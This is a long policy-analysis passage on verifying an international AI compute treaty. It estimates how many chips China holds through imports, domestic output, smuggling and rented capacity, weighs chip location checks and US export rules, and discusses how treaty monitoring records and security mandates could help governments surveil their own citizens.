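The calculation adds up all the chips a country has acquired, then subtracts those that have failed and those it has declared. Whatever remains is either hidden or a mistake in the count:

imports + domestic output + smuggled chips − losses − declared chips.

Suppose a country has imported 2 million chips, which outsiders know to within 5 per cent, and made 1 million, which they know to within 25 per cent. Ignore smuggling and losses for now. The import figure could be wrong by 100,000 and the domestic figure by 250,000. If the two errors are independent, they will sometimes cancel, and the combined uncertainty is

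√(100,000² + 250,000²) ≈ 270,000 chips.

If the country declares 2.75 million chips, the missing 250,000 could be a very large secret cluster or a miscount. With 270,000 H100s running at half their peak speed, the country could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about nine days.

Most of this uncertainty comes from domestic output. Halving the error on imports would reduce the total error to 255,000, while halving the error on domestic output would reduce it to 160,000. A stock of 3 million chips is therefore harder to account for when a country makes more of them itself.

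| Imported | Made at home | Combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 million | 270,000 |
| 1 million | 2 million | 500,000 |
| None | 3 million | 750,000 |

The account also becomes less useful as training requires fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing that a dangerous model needs, which would force a treaty to lower its limits over time. If the number of chips needed fell by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 270,000 chips today would take 30,000 in two years. Even with perfect import records, outsiders would then have to know domestic output to within 3 per cent.

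A dishonest state could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. If 5 per cent of its 3 million chips failed in a year, it could write off 150,000 and might add some working chips to that total. Inspectors could reduce this problem by asking to see the broken chips.

### Estimates for China

The newsletter ChinaTalk tried this calculation in the spring of 2026 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which converts every chip into H100-equivalents based on how much arithmetic it can do. The ranges are 90 per cent intervals.

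| Source of chips | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic output | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. If their errors are independent, the range for that total is roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million. If China declared 1.8 million, outsiders could not rule out another 900,000, which is more than three times the uncertainty in the invented example.

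The error on domestic output is near the 25 per cent in the example. Legal imports are known most accurately because the sellers are public companies. Smuggling accounts for most of the difference. ChinaTalk also did not subtract burnt-out chips, so the true total may be lower.

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models need, reached almost the same total of 2.8 million, including rented chips. This agreement gives the total some support, but not much, because ChinaTalk claims confidence only within an order of magnitude. Governments could make better estimates with confidential sales records, but these would help most with legal imports, where the uncertainty is already smallest.

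Converting chips into H100-equivalents can also mislead. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia weakened to satisfy American export rules, and together they count as only about 224,000 H100s. But the H20 has a lot of memory and may run trained models better than an H100. A treaty that measured chips only by their arithmetic speed would understate what such chips can do.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power depend on what they count. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Using customs records and Chinese production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in China. ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips, is about 14 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats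 figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds because much of the infrastructure is opaque.

### Smuggling

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the AI computing inside China and is comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the time.

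Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One started from indictments and news reports, which alleged the smuggling of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted this number because some allegations may be false, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling had been detected, with a central guess of 25 per cent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this rate. If every allegation were true, 300,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 at 80 per cent detection and 3 million at 10 per cent.

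The other method started with dealers in China, where reporters had found dozens selling restricted chips. The analysts multiplied the probable number of dealers by the probable sales of each and added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers. This gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 on news of this case alone.

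The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents computing to Chinese customers and denies smuggling. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the known facts support more than one reading. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them, but later said it had identified substantially all the chips after visiting more warehouses. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls by more than a third. Grunewald also relays a report by The Information, based on two unnamed sources, that a Megaspeed executive had helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China through other companies. If that is true, Epoch AI's estimate may be too low.

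Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, contrasts this with Huang's testimony to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, when he said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Nvidia sells through a long chain of server makers and cloud companies, and Caro argues that its business never required it to know where the chips ended up. This gap in an American company's records weakens the claim that democracies can simply count what they sell.

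Trade and electricity data can fill part of the gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. In Thailand, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would have taken more than 100 MW, and the country's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total.

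Much of this evidence exists because selling restricted American chips is legal in China. Dealers can advertise, and customs officers have no reason to hide the imports. A treaty would require the Chinese government to declare every large cluster, so buyers for a secret one would have to avoid the open market. Outsiders might then learn less about smuggling than they do now. But if the treaty allowed China to buy chips legally, ordinary companies would have less reason to use smugglers, and any illicit sale would look more suspicious.

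### Licensed sales and Chinese output

American export rules have changed repeatedly since October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China, and the US government restricted several of those too. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of one of them, the H20, by April 2025, when the US government began to require licences for it. The US lifted this restriction in July, but the Institute for Progress notes that Chinese regulators then banned purchases, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had approved for the country. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

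Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. That 2026 output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, which will be equivalent to 23 million H100s, but it is about 22 times the computing power of all the licensed H200s. Outsiders can count the licensed H200s almost exactly, but they have to estimate Huawei's output.

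Memory is the best available check on Huawei. Epoch AI based its figure for 2026 on how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese memory of a slower, more plentiful kind | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

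On these figures, about two-thirds of Huawei's chips already need no foreign memory, so even a complete record of South Korean and American sales would cover only about a third of its production. The stockpile should run out this year, after which foreign memory makers may be able to trace an even smaller share of the chips.

Analysts also disagree widely about the total. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank that favours relying on the chip lead, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, in 2026. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, Epoch AI's figure is more than twice the top of that range. Huawei trails far behind Nvidia on either estimate, so the difference hardly matters to an argument about who is ahead. It matters more for a treaty, because it leaves uncertain whether chips equivalent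 to several hundred thousand H100s exist.

American export controls slow Huawei's growth. Without advanced lithography machines, SMIC probably won't be able to make much denser processors before the end of the decade. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. But because Nvidia's output is growing, even a constant share of it would be a growing number of chips, and the uncertainty in any count of China's chips depends on that number. So democracies could keep a large lead in AI computing while losing track of how much China has.

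Denying China chips can also make it harder to count the chips it has. When Nvidia could sell the H20 there, outsiders knew fairly precisely how much of China's computing power came from that chip. Bans reduce China's total supply but shift demand towards smugglers and Huawei, the two sources outsiders know least about. A government that mainly wanted to verify a treaty might therefore prefer to sell China more chips than a government that mainly wanted to stay ahead would.

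### Rented chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it rents in Malaysia or the United States, where they do not appear in any count of China's own stock. ChinaTalk doubts that large training runs on rented chips are feasible from so far away. That doubt seems too optimistic, because the chips exchange most of their data with each other inside the data center, and the customer only has to send instructions and training data.

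Much of the uncertainty about rented computing comes from secrecy in open societies. ChinaTalk asked the four large American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would answer. These machines are usually in places where the United States or a friendly government could demand the information, which they could not do for a cluster on a Chinese military base.

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for anyone who knowingly supplies or transfers advanced chips for data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and the rule adds together data centres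 that operate as one. Anyone already serving such customers has 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although it exempts many American-owned buyers.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from evading existing controls through data centres in third countries. Licence applications could also give the US government its first systematic record of who rents computing to Chinese companies. But data centres that rent out just under the limit would not have to apply, and a hundred unconnected ones could together supply the equivalent of more than 70,000 H100s.

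### Chips that report their location

Diversion would be easier to detect if chips could prove their location. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. A dishonest owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 km away. A chip in Malaysia could answer a server in neighbouring Singapore in one or two milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26, so its owner could not pass it off as one in Malaysia.

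The method fails if someone extracts the key and installs it in another device near the server. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem and think that chips probably need better protection against tampering. An owner can also disconnect a chip. The lack of a response would show that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require checks of this kind on exported AI chips. It is one of three chip-security bills that Congress may include in its annual defence act, whose final text is due this month. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's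 representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, in private that the company could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing.

The bill may require less than its supporters suggest. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic visits to the buyer, and gives it up to a year to impose one. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move incriminating items off-site before inspectors arrived if visits were regular. The objection is sensible, but random visits would largely meet it.

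Even a strict version of the bill would have limited value for a treaty. It covers chips that leave the United States or move within foreign countries, so it would not track chips that stay in the United States or any that Huawei makes. Chips already in China would be hard to include, since their owners would have little reason to cooperate. The bill would help most with chips in Southeast Asia, where much of the known diversion has occurred. Governments would also learn a good deal from location reports about who owns computing power, and some could misuse that information.

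Beijing has strongly opposed American chip controls. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip. A year later, when Congress moved to add the chip measures to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If suspicion of tracking leads Chinese companies to buy from Huawei instead, location checks will leave outsiders able to count even fewer of those companies' chips.

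### Costs to companies and Chinese consent

Supply controls shift much of the work of verification to companies in open societies. Nvidia loses sales, cloud companies have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and chip factories have to check who their processors are for. Companies in Malaysia or Brazil face American licence rules even if their countries have no treaty obligations. A Chinese company that buys from Huawei avoids most of this. Supply controls may thus reduce the advantage a closed state gets from secrecy while increasing the open state's commercial burden.

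Using chip sales records for verification could also expose American companies' secrets. In a reciprocal treaty, China would want the same records to check the American declaration, and they would show which American laboratories were expanding and how quickly. China would also have to trust figures kept by companies and governments allied with its rival, and might reasonably ask whether they would report chips made for an American intelligence agency.

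China can retaliate as well. It cut off exports of rare earths and magnets to the United States, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington had to allow Nvidia sales again to restart the shipments, according to SemiAnalysis. Beijing promised "necessary measures" after Washington announced the November 2026 rule on rented computing (CNA, *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*, 2026).

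These disputes matter for verification because a count of chips cannot replace inspectors. If the count comes up 250,000 chips short, inspectors still have to find out whether the missing chips exist, and they need China's consent to inspect sites there. China may refuse if it sees the count as part of a campaign to hold it back. But so far Beijing has mainly objected to being denied chips and to hidden tracking, and it might react differently to a count that came with permission to buy chips.

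In the bargaining model, a good account of the chip supply would help because better outside detection leaves less for inspectors to find out. But the model omits the possibility that the method used to improve detection could make the closed state less willing to negotiate.

### Relying on a coalition of democracies

Some people would rely on control of the chip supply instead of a treaty with China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that democracies coordinate their regulation of AI, share chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. According to Ryan's critical summary, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), he treats worldwide participation as a longer-term aim.

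The case for relying on chip controls is that they need no Chinese consent and use an advantage democracies already have. The most capable models need huge numbers of chips, and China can neither make nor buy enough to catch up soon. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites Huawei's weakness as a reason to keep the controls. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that international verification might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if export controls and very strong security for model weights preserved the American lead. Washington could then control frontier AI development through domestic law. They add that export controls would make a later treaty easier to verify by concentrating chips in fewer countries.

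Ryan replies that the dangers Amodei describes, such as biological weapons designed with AI, would not stop at the coalition's borders, so verification has to reach wherever the risks are. Ryan also argues that countries are more likely to obey rules they helped to write, and takes as a model the nuclear inspection system, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

*The Manhattan Trap* warns that a coalition could provoke a war. If advanced AI would let its owner defeat any rival, and the coalition openly seeks that power, China and Russia have reason to attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeds. This objection is strong against a coalition that races for military dominance, but much weaker against one that uses its position only to count chips and prevent secret purchases.

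China will probably remain far behind in total computing until at least 2030, as the coalition's supporters argue. That gap limits what China could achieve by cheating, but it does not show whether China is cheating. With the best public estimates, the chip account could miss the equivalent of 900,000 H100s, while the largest Chinese campus that Epoch AI has measured contains about 81,000. The account can rule out China secretly matching the whole American industry, but not a hidden cluster ten times the size of that campus.

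## How a host government could use treaty monitoring to watch its own people

Records that let foreigners count a country's chips would also contain information about the people who use those chips. The host government would see much of that information before any foreigner did.

Suppose a university researcher rents 64 H100s from a domestic cloud company for a week to train a speech-recognition model for a minority language. At $2 an hour per chip, the rental would cost about $21,500. At half their peak speed, the chips would do about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, enough for the run to need approval and monitoring under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The table shows one plausible arrangement for the records.

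| Record | Who holds the data | Who holds the keys | What the host could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Owner, national authority, inspectorate | National authority | Which companies and universities have large clusters |
| Customer identity checks | Cloud company | Cloud company | The researcher's name, who pays for her work and where she logs in |
| Usage logs | Cloud company, with copies for regulators | Cloud company | When she trained, on how many chips and perhaps with whom |
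| Attestations | Inspectorate, perhaps the national authority | Chip maker issues the signing keys | Which software a company's chips ran |
| Camera images | Inspectorate, perhaps the national authority | Inspectorate, or both jointly | Who entered the server room |
| Staff lists | Operator, national authority | Operator | Which technicians could talk to inspectors, or belong to a dissident group |

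Signing an attestation prevents forgery but does not hide the contents. Hiding them requires encryption, and anyone with the decryption key can read them. An international inspectorate could hold the only decryption key for its camera images, but not for a cloud company's customer records, because the company has to read those to bill its customers.

Cloud companies already collect much of this data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) lists names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses, device identifiers and times of access. Proposals for identity checks differ in how much they would add. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) would rely on the amount of computing a customer orders, so the company would not need to look at code or data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have cloud companies verify identities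 and document what customers planned to do above a set amount of computing. The companies would also log all use under each person's identity and open their records to regulators. The narrower scheme would show the host that the researcher had rented 64 chips, and the broader one would also show that she was working on the minority's language.

The number of people in these records depends on the threshold. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover runs costing as little as about $11,000 at the same price, which a university department or campaign group could afford. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the smallest run covered costs about $112 million, so only a few companies and governments would appear.

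High thresholds may be hard to keep, however, because a customer could split a run of 10^26 FLOP among 10,000 accounts, and cloud companies could catch this only by comparing small customers with one another. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. In that case, monitoring would have to cover small data centres too, which would expose many more people to it.

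### Access through the national authority

The national authority could simply pass the chip register and its other records to the police.

In China, treaty monitoring would add fairly little to what the police can already learn about a particular person. Since 2017 the Cybersecurity Law has required internet and phone companies to verify their users' real identities, keep network logs for at least six months, and help the police and security services. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must register them with the internet regulator. The government can already see most of the hardware through its national computing platform.

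To find out who is using rented chips, the police now probably have to start with a suspect or a company. A central treaty database that recorded every customer's identity and purpose would let them start with a kind of work, such as speech recognition in Uyghur or Tibetan, and get a list of everyone doing it. The list would include researchers even if nobody had suspected them of anything.

Inspections would also create sensitive records. If inspectors interviewed staff, escorts from the national authority would know who had spoken to them and for how long, and door logs could confirm it. If an accusation followed a week later, the host would have a short list of people to question. Inspectors could lengthen the list by interviewing a large random sample, but this would not protect an engineer who was one of only two or three people who knew about a hidden cluster.

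### Orders to companies

Even when only the cloud company holds the records, the police can order it to hand them over. In April 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send abroad his notes on a government order about press coverage of the Tiananmen Square anniversary. Yahoo gave the authorities account information that linked an IP address and a time of use to his newspaper's office. In 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for giving state secrets to foreigners. Cloud companies also routinely hold their users' IP addresses and times of use.

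Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. A treaty could extend the reach of these powers without changing domestic law. If it required a cloud company to keep logs for three years instead of six months, police who ordered the company to hand over its logs would get six times as much data.

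Some chips can encrypt a customer's data so that even the cloud company cannot read it or hand it over. This would protect the researcher's recordings, but it would not hide her name or the fact that she used 64 chips for a week.

American export rules are already spreading identity checks. Under the November 2026 rule on rented computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), overseas data centres are expected to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. In January 2026 the US government made customer screening a condition for exporting some AI chips to China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The checks are meant to show the US government whether the wrong companies are getting computing power. But companies in the host country will often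 hold the files, and the local police can ask for them too.

Storing records abroad offers only partial protection. According to American prosecutors, an engineer at Twitter in California looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015 while secretly working for Saudi officials. An inspectorate that kept its database in Geneva or Vienna would need to guard against similar spying by its own staff, especially if member governments nominated them.

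### Equipment and skills with a second use

A government could also keep using monitoring equipment after it had served the treaty's purpose, or use it for other purposes from the start. Telephone networks provide the best-documented precedents, because most governments require phone companies to build in a way for police to wiretap calls.

Between August 2004 and March 2005, intruders used a wiretapping function meant for police to tap more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece, including the prime minister's. The function had arrived in a software update from Ericsson, which made the network's switches. Vodafone had not bought the companion software that police would have used to order taps and that would have recorded them. The intruders installed a hidden program that turned on the taps and sent copies of the calls to prepaid phones. In 2024 American officials disclosed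 that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies and copied some of the information police had requested under court orders.

Outsiders were to blame in the American case and probably in the Greek one, but in Iran the government was suspected. Nokia Siemens Networks, a European company, supplied a phone-monitoring centre there in 2008. After the mass protests of 2009, one of the company's executives told the European Parliament of credible reports that Iran had used telecommunications monitoring to suppress dissent.

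AI monitoring equipment that reads serial numbers or measures a cluster's power consumption would be of little use to a secret police force. But software that links accounts to people, or recognises faces at a server-room door, would work just as well for tracking members of a banned trade union.

Skills can be reused in the same way. Former American intelligence staff worked for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in a hacking unit called Project Raven, which spied on human rights activists as well as suspected militants. In 2021 three of them agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve American criminal charges. An AI treaty would teach officials in many countries to analyse usage logs and spot linked accounts, and those officials might later work for a security service.

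### The comparison with nuclear cameras

Large-scale remote monitoring already exists. By 2022 the IAEA had access to more than 1,790 data streams from equipment in 32 states. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that cameras, seals and radiation sensors run without an inspector present and can send their data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna or a regional office. The agency recently approved routine use of this transmission at reactors in the UAE. It may use image-recognition software to review the pictures from seven facilities in Canada.

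Host governments share some of this equipment. According to the IAEA, national authorities have supplied cameras for joint use and developed software to review the data. There seems to be no public case of a government using these cameras to find dissidents, and it would learn little by trying, because the cameras are aimed at nuclear material and record workers only incidentally. The training that the agency gives national officials is similarly harmless, since skill in accounting for uranium is of little use to a secret police force.

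A usage log differs from a monitoring camera in a nuclear facility because it records what somebody did. The closest AI equivalent of the camera would be a sensor that counted chips or confirmed that nobody had moved them. The host would learn almost nothing from it about the researchers using the chips.

When relations break down, a host government may keep the monitoring data, as Iran did with nuclear inspections. In February 2021 it let IAEA cameras at some sites continue recording but kept the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. A government that expelled AI inspectors could likewise keep their equipment and any data stored in it, and could continue to watch the data centres' users after the inspectors had lost access.

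### American computing in Gulf monarchies

The UAE and Saudi Arabia host, or plan to host, large AI data centres that American companies supply or help to run. No treaty covers these data centres, but the conditions the US attaches to the chips create similar monitoring under authoritarian governments.

The largest project is a planned 5 GW campus in the UAE, led by the Emirati company G42. The first part of the campus, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion. OpenAI is its main tenant and co-operator, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

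*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares four Gulf deals and shows that control of the computing systems varies between them. In one, Microsoft runs its own cloud inside G42's data centre, and a joint committee reviews compliance. In another, the Saudi company Humain was expected to own and run the whole system, using Nvidia chips. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns. A police request for customer records would therefore go to an American company in the first deal and to Humain in the second.

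In November 2025 the US government approved the export of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and Humain. It required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). G42 says it will run American chips in a separate environment with staff screening, access controls, and continuous monitoring and logging. The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* reports that the company also plans to verify the chips' location and continuously monitor how they are used.

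Washington wants these measures mainly to keep the chips away from China. They also give a company under the national security adviser's control a detailed record of who uses the chips and who works on them. The adviser's government has a long record of punishing critics. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes how a court in 2025 upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents from a mass trial. Computer Weekly summarises findings by the research group Freedom House that the UAE has no independent judiciary or media and represses expression through surveillance.

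There is no public evidence that anyone has used G42's chip logs against dissidents. The Emirati government also has more direct methods, as Project Raven showed. People's conversations with AI models would be far more useful than chip logs for learning what they think. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models, Reuters reports. Hosting AI services in an authoritarian state may therefore be much more dangerous than monitoring the chips.

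American oversight offers Emirati users little protection. The US has a programme for approving overseas data centres in advance, but none in the Gulf appeared to have joined it by October 2025. Chavez points out that even if some did, Washington would not necessarily learn who received computing time or how they trained their models. He also warns that American companies might compromise on human rights to keep Gulf funding. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, OpenAI has signed agreements covering public services in Abu Dhabi, and regional funds are reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. In *Bad For Human Rights And For Business*, the digital-rights group Access Now has urged Amazon to halt the launch of its cloud data centres in Saudi Arabia.

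### What could prevent misuse

The simplest protection is to collect less data. A cloud company could tell the inspectorate only that no customer had exceeded the threshold, and delete the detailed logs after a few weeks. But inspectors who later suspected a violation would want those logs, so governments would press companies to keep them longer. Replacing customers' names with numbers gives only limited protection. If only one university in a province rented 64 chips that week, the police would know whose number it was.

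Monitoring devices could also be built to run only software signed by both the host and the other parties, so that the host could not secretly add face recognition to a camera. Signing would not control how officials used the data from approved software. A signature check at start-up might also miss later changes. It would not have caught the intruders in Greece, who altered the switches' software while it was running.

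Joint custody would require the host and a foreign party to unlock the data together. In a more ambitious version, Harack and colleagues propose installing verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that all sides have checked. Software there could examine sensitive records and reveal only whether a rule had been broken. The host government would learn that the researcher's run was legal, but not who she was.

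Even if a foreign party held the key, the cloud company would still have the original records, and domestic police could demand them. The key-holder might also give in to pressure from the host. If the host threatened to expel the inspectors unless they helped to identify an alleged terrorist, the other parties might decide that saving the treaty mattered more than refusing.

Auditors could check who had searched the database and why, which might expose an official who looked up the researcher without a reason. But few people know these systems well, and some of those who do helped build them. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026), a consultancy's paper on securing American AI abroad, discusses G42's monitoring and discloses that the consultancy's team had helped design part of it while at another firm. The disclosure is proper, but an audit by that team would be less convincing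 than one by outsiders. And in a country without independent courts or newspapers, even an honest auditor might be able to report abuse only to the government responsible for it.

### The same records in a democracy

Democracies also misuse monitoring data. An American law known as Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had improperly searched this data for information about Americans, including people arrested at protests in 2020 and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers had found many of the improper searches, and the public eventually learned of them. A Chinese researcher whose government misused monitoring data could not count on either internal review or public disclosure.

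An American researcher would lose more privacy than a Chinese one if both countries adopted the same identity checks. The United States does not generally require people who rent computing power to prove who they are. Even the checks the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 covered only foreign customers. A treaty could therefore give the US government identity records it does not have, while the Chinese government would mostly get better-organised records of what it can already demand.

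The danger may be greatest in countries between these two, where the government wants to watch its people and no court will stop it, but it lacks China's registration rules and technical staff. A treaty could require such a government to introduce identity checks, help it pay for the equipment, and train officials to run the checks.

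## When security mandates become cover for repression

A treaty can help a repressive government even if nobody misuses the monitoring equipment, because security treaties usually require members to pass criminal laws. International rules on terrorism, terrorist financing and cybercrime, for example, require every government to ban or monitor loosely defined activities. International bodies press governments that have done too little, but rarely ask whom the others have prosecuted. A government can therefore write a broad law, use it against its opponents, and tell foreign critics that it is meeting an international obligation.

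### A duty to punish terrorism

Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373* (2001) obliged every state to treat terrorist acts as serious crimes, freeze terrorists' money and deny them safe haven. States had 90 days to tell a new committee what they had done to comply. The resolution did not define terrorism, which governments had disagreed about how to define for decades. Leaving out a definition presumably helped it pass quickly. The resolution mentions human rights only in a paragraph on screening asylum seekers. The next paragraph calls on states not to accept claims of political motivation as grounds for refusing to extradite alleged terrorists.

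The UN Security Council did not mention a general duty to protect human rights in a counter-terrorism resolution until 2003, according to the UN's crime office, UNODC (2019). In 2004 it described the violent acts it meant by terrorism, but did not require governments to adopt that description.

At least 140 governments passed counter-terrorism laws between 2001 and 2018. Ní Aoláin (2019), then the UN's independent special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, found in *Impact of measures to address terrorism and violent extremism on civic space* that some of these laws treat any spoken criticism of the state as terrorism. In December 2020 a Saudi terrorism court sentenced Loujain al-Hathloul, who had campaigned for women's right to drive, to nearly six years in prison. The case against her included her contacts with foreign journalists and diplomats.

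Special rapporteurs write to governments about alleged abuses. Between 2005 and 2018, 66 per cent of the relevant letters from Ní Aoláin and her predecessors concerned security measures used against civil society. She took this as a sign of "the hard-wiring of misuse". *Impact of counter-terrorism measures on civil society and civic space* (Ní Aoláin, 2023) summarises her later global study for the UN General Assembly. Of the study's 110 written submissions, 35 per cent described arbitrary detention and 27 per cent described torture or other ill-treatment. These figures show that abuse occurs in many countries, but not how common it is, because people with a complaint are more likely to write in.

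The study also found little independent oversight of counter-terrorism laws. In nearly 100 of the letters it reviewed, UN human rights experts analysed national security laws in detail and explained how to bring them into line with human rights law. Governments had followed little of this advice.

### Passenger lists and fingerprints

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2396* (2017), which mainly concerned fighters returning from wars abroad, went beyond criminal law. It requires every state to obtain passenger details from airlines, keep watch lists of known and suspected terrorists, and build systems to collect biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images. The American delegate said "all countries, not just a few" would now develop such systems, according to the meeting record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2017).

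Each of these duties comes with a phrase about respecting human rights or international law. Privacy International's *Right to privacy at the UN in 2017* called such wording "tokenistic at best" unless followed by clear guidance on how far states may intrude on privacy. The criticism seems fair, since each government decides for itself who is a suspected terrorist. To recognise one suspect at an airport, a government also has to check everyone who passes through.

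The resolution encourages states to share their lists and calls for technical help to those that cannot build the systems alone. Once governments exchange lists, one may stop a dissident at its border because another calls that person a terrorist.

### The rule on non-profits

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, took on terrorist financing in October 2001. In one of its standards, Recommendation 8, it tells countries to protect non-profit organisations from terrorists who might raise or move money through them. As late as 2012, it issued guidance asking countries to consider making non-profits register, publish detailed annual accounts and keep records of every transaction. Possible penalties included freezing accounts and removing trustees.

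FATF's standards are not legally binding, but FATF evaluates countries and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses, which can make foreign banks wary of them. Governments therefore have a strong reason to show that they are acting.

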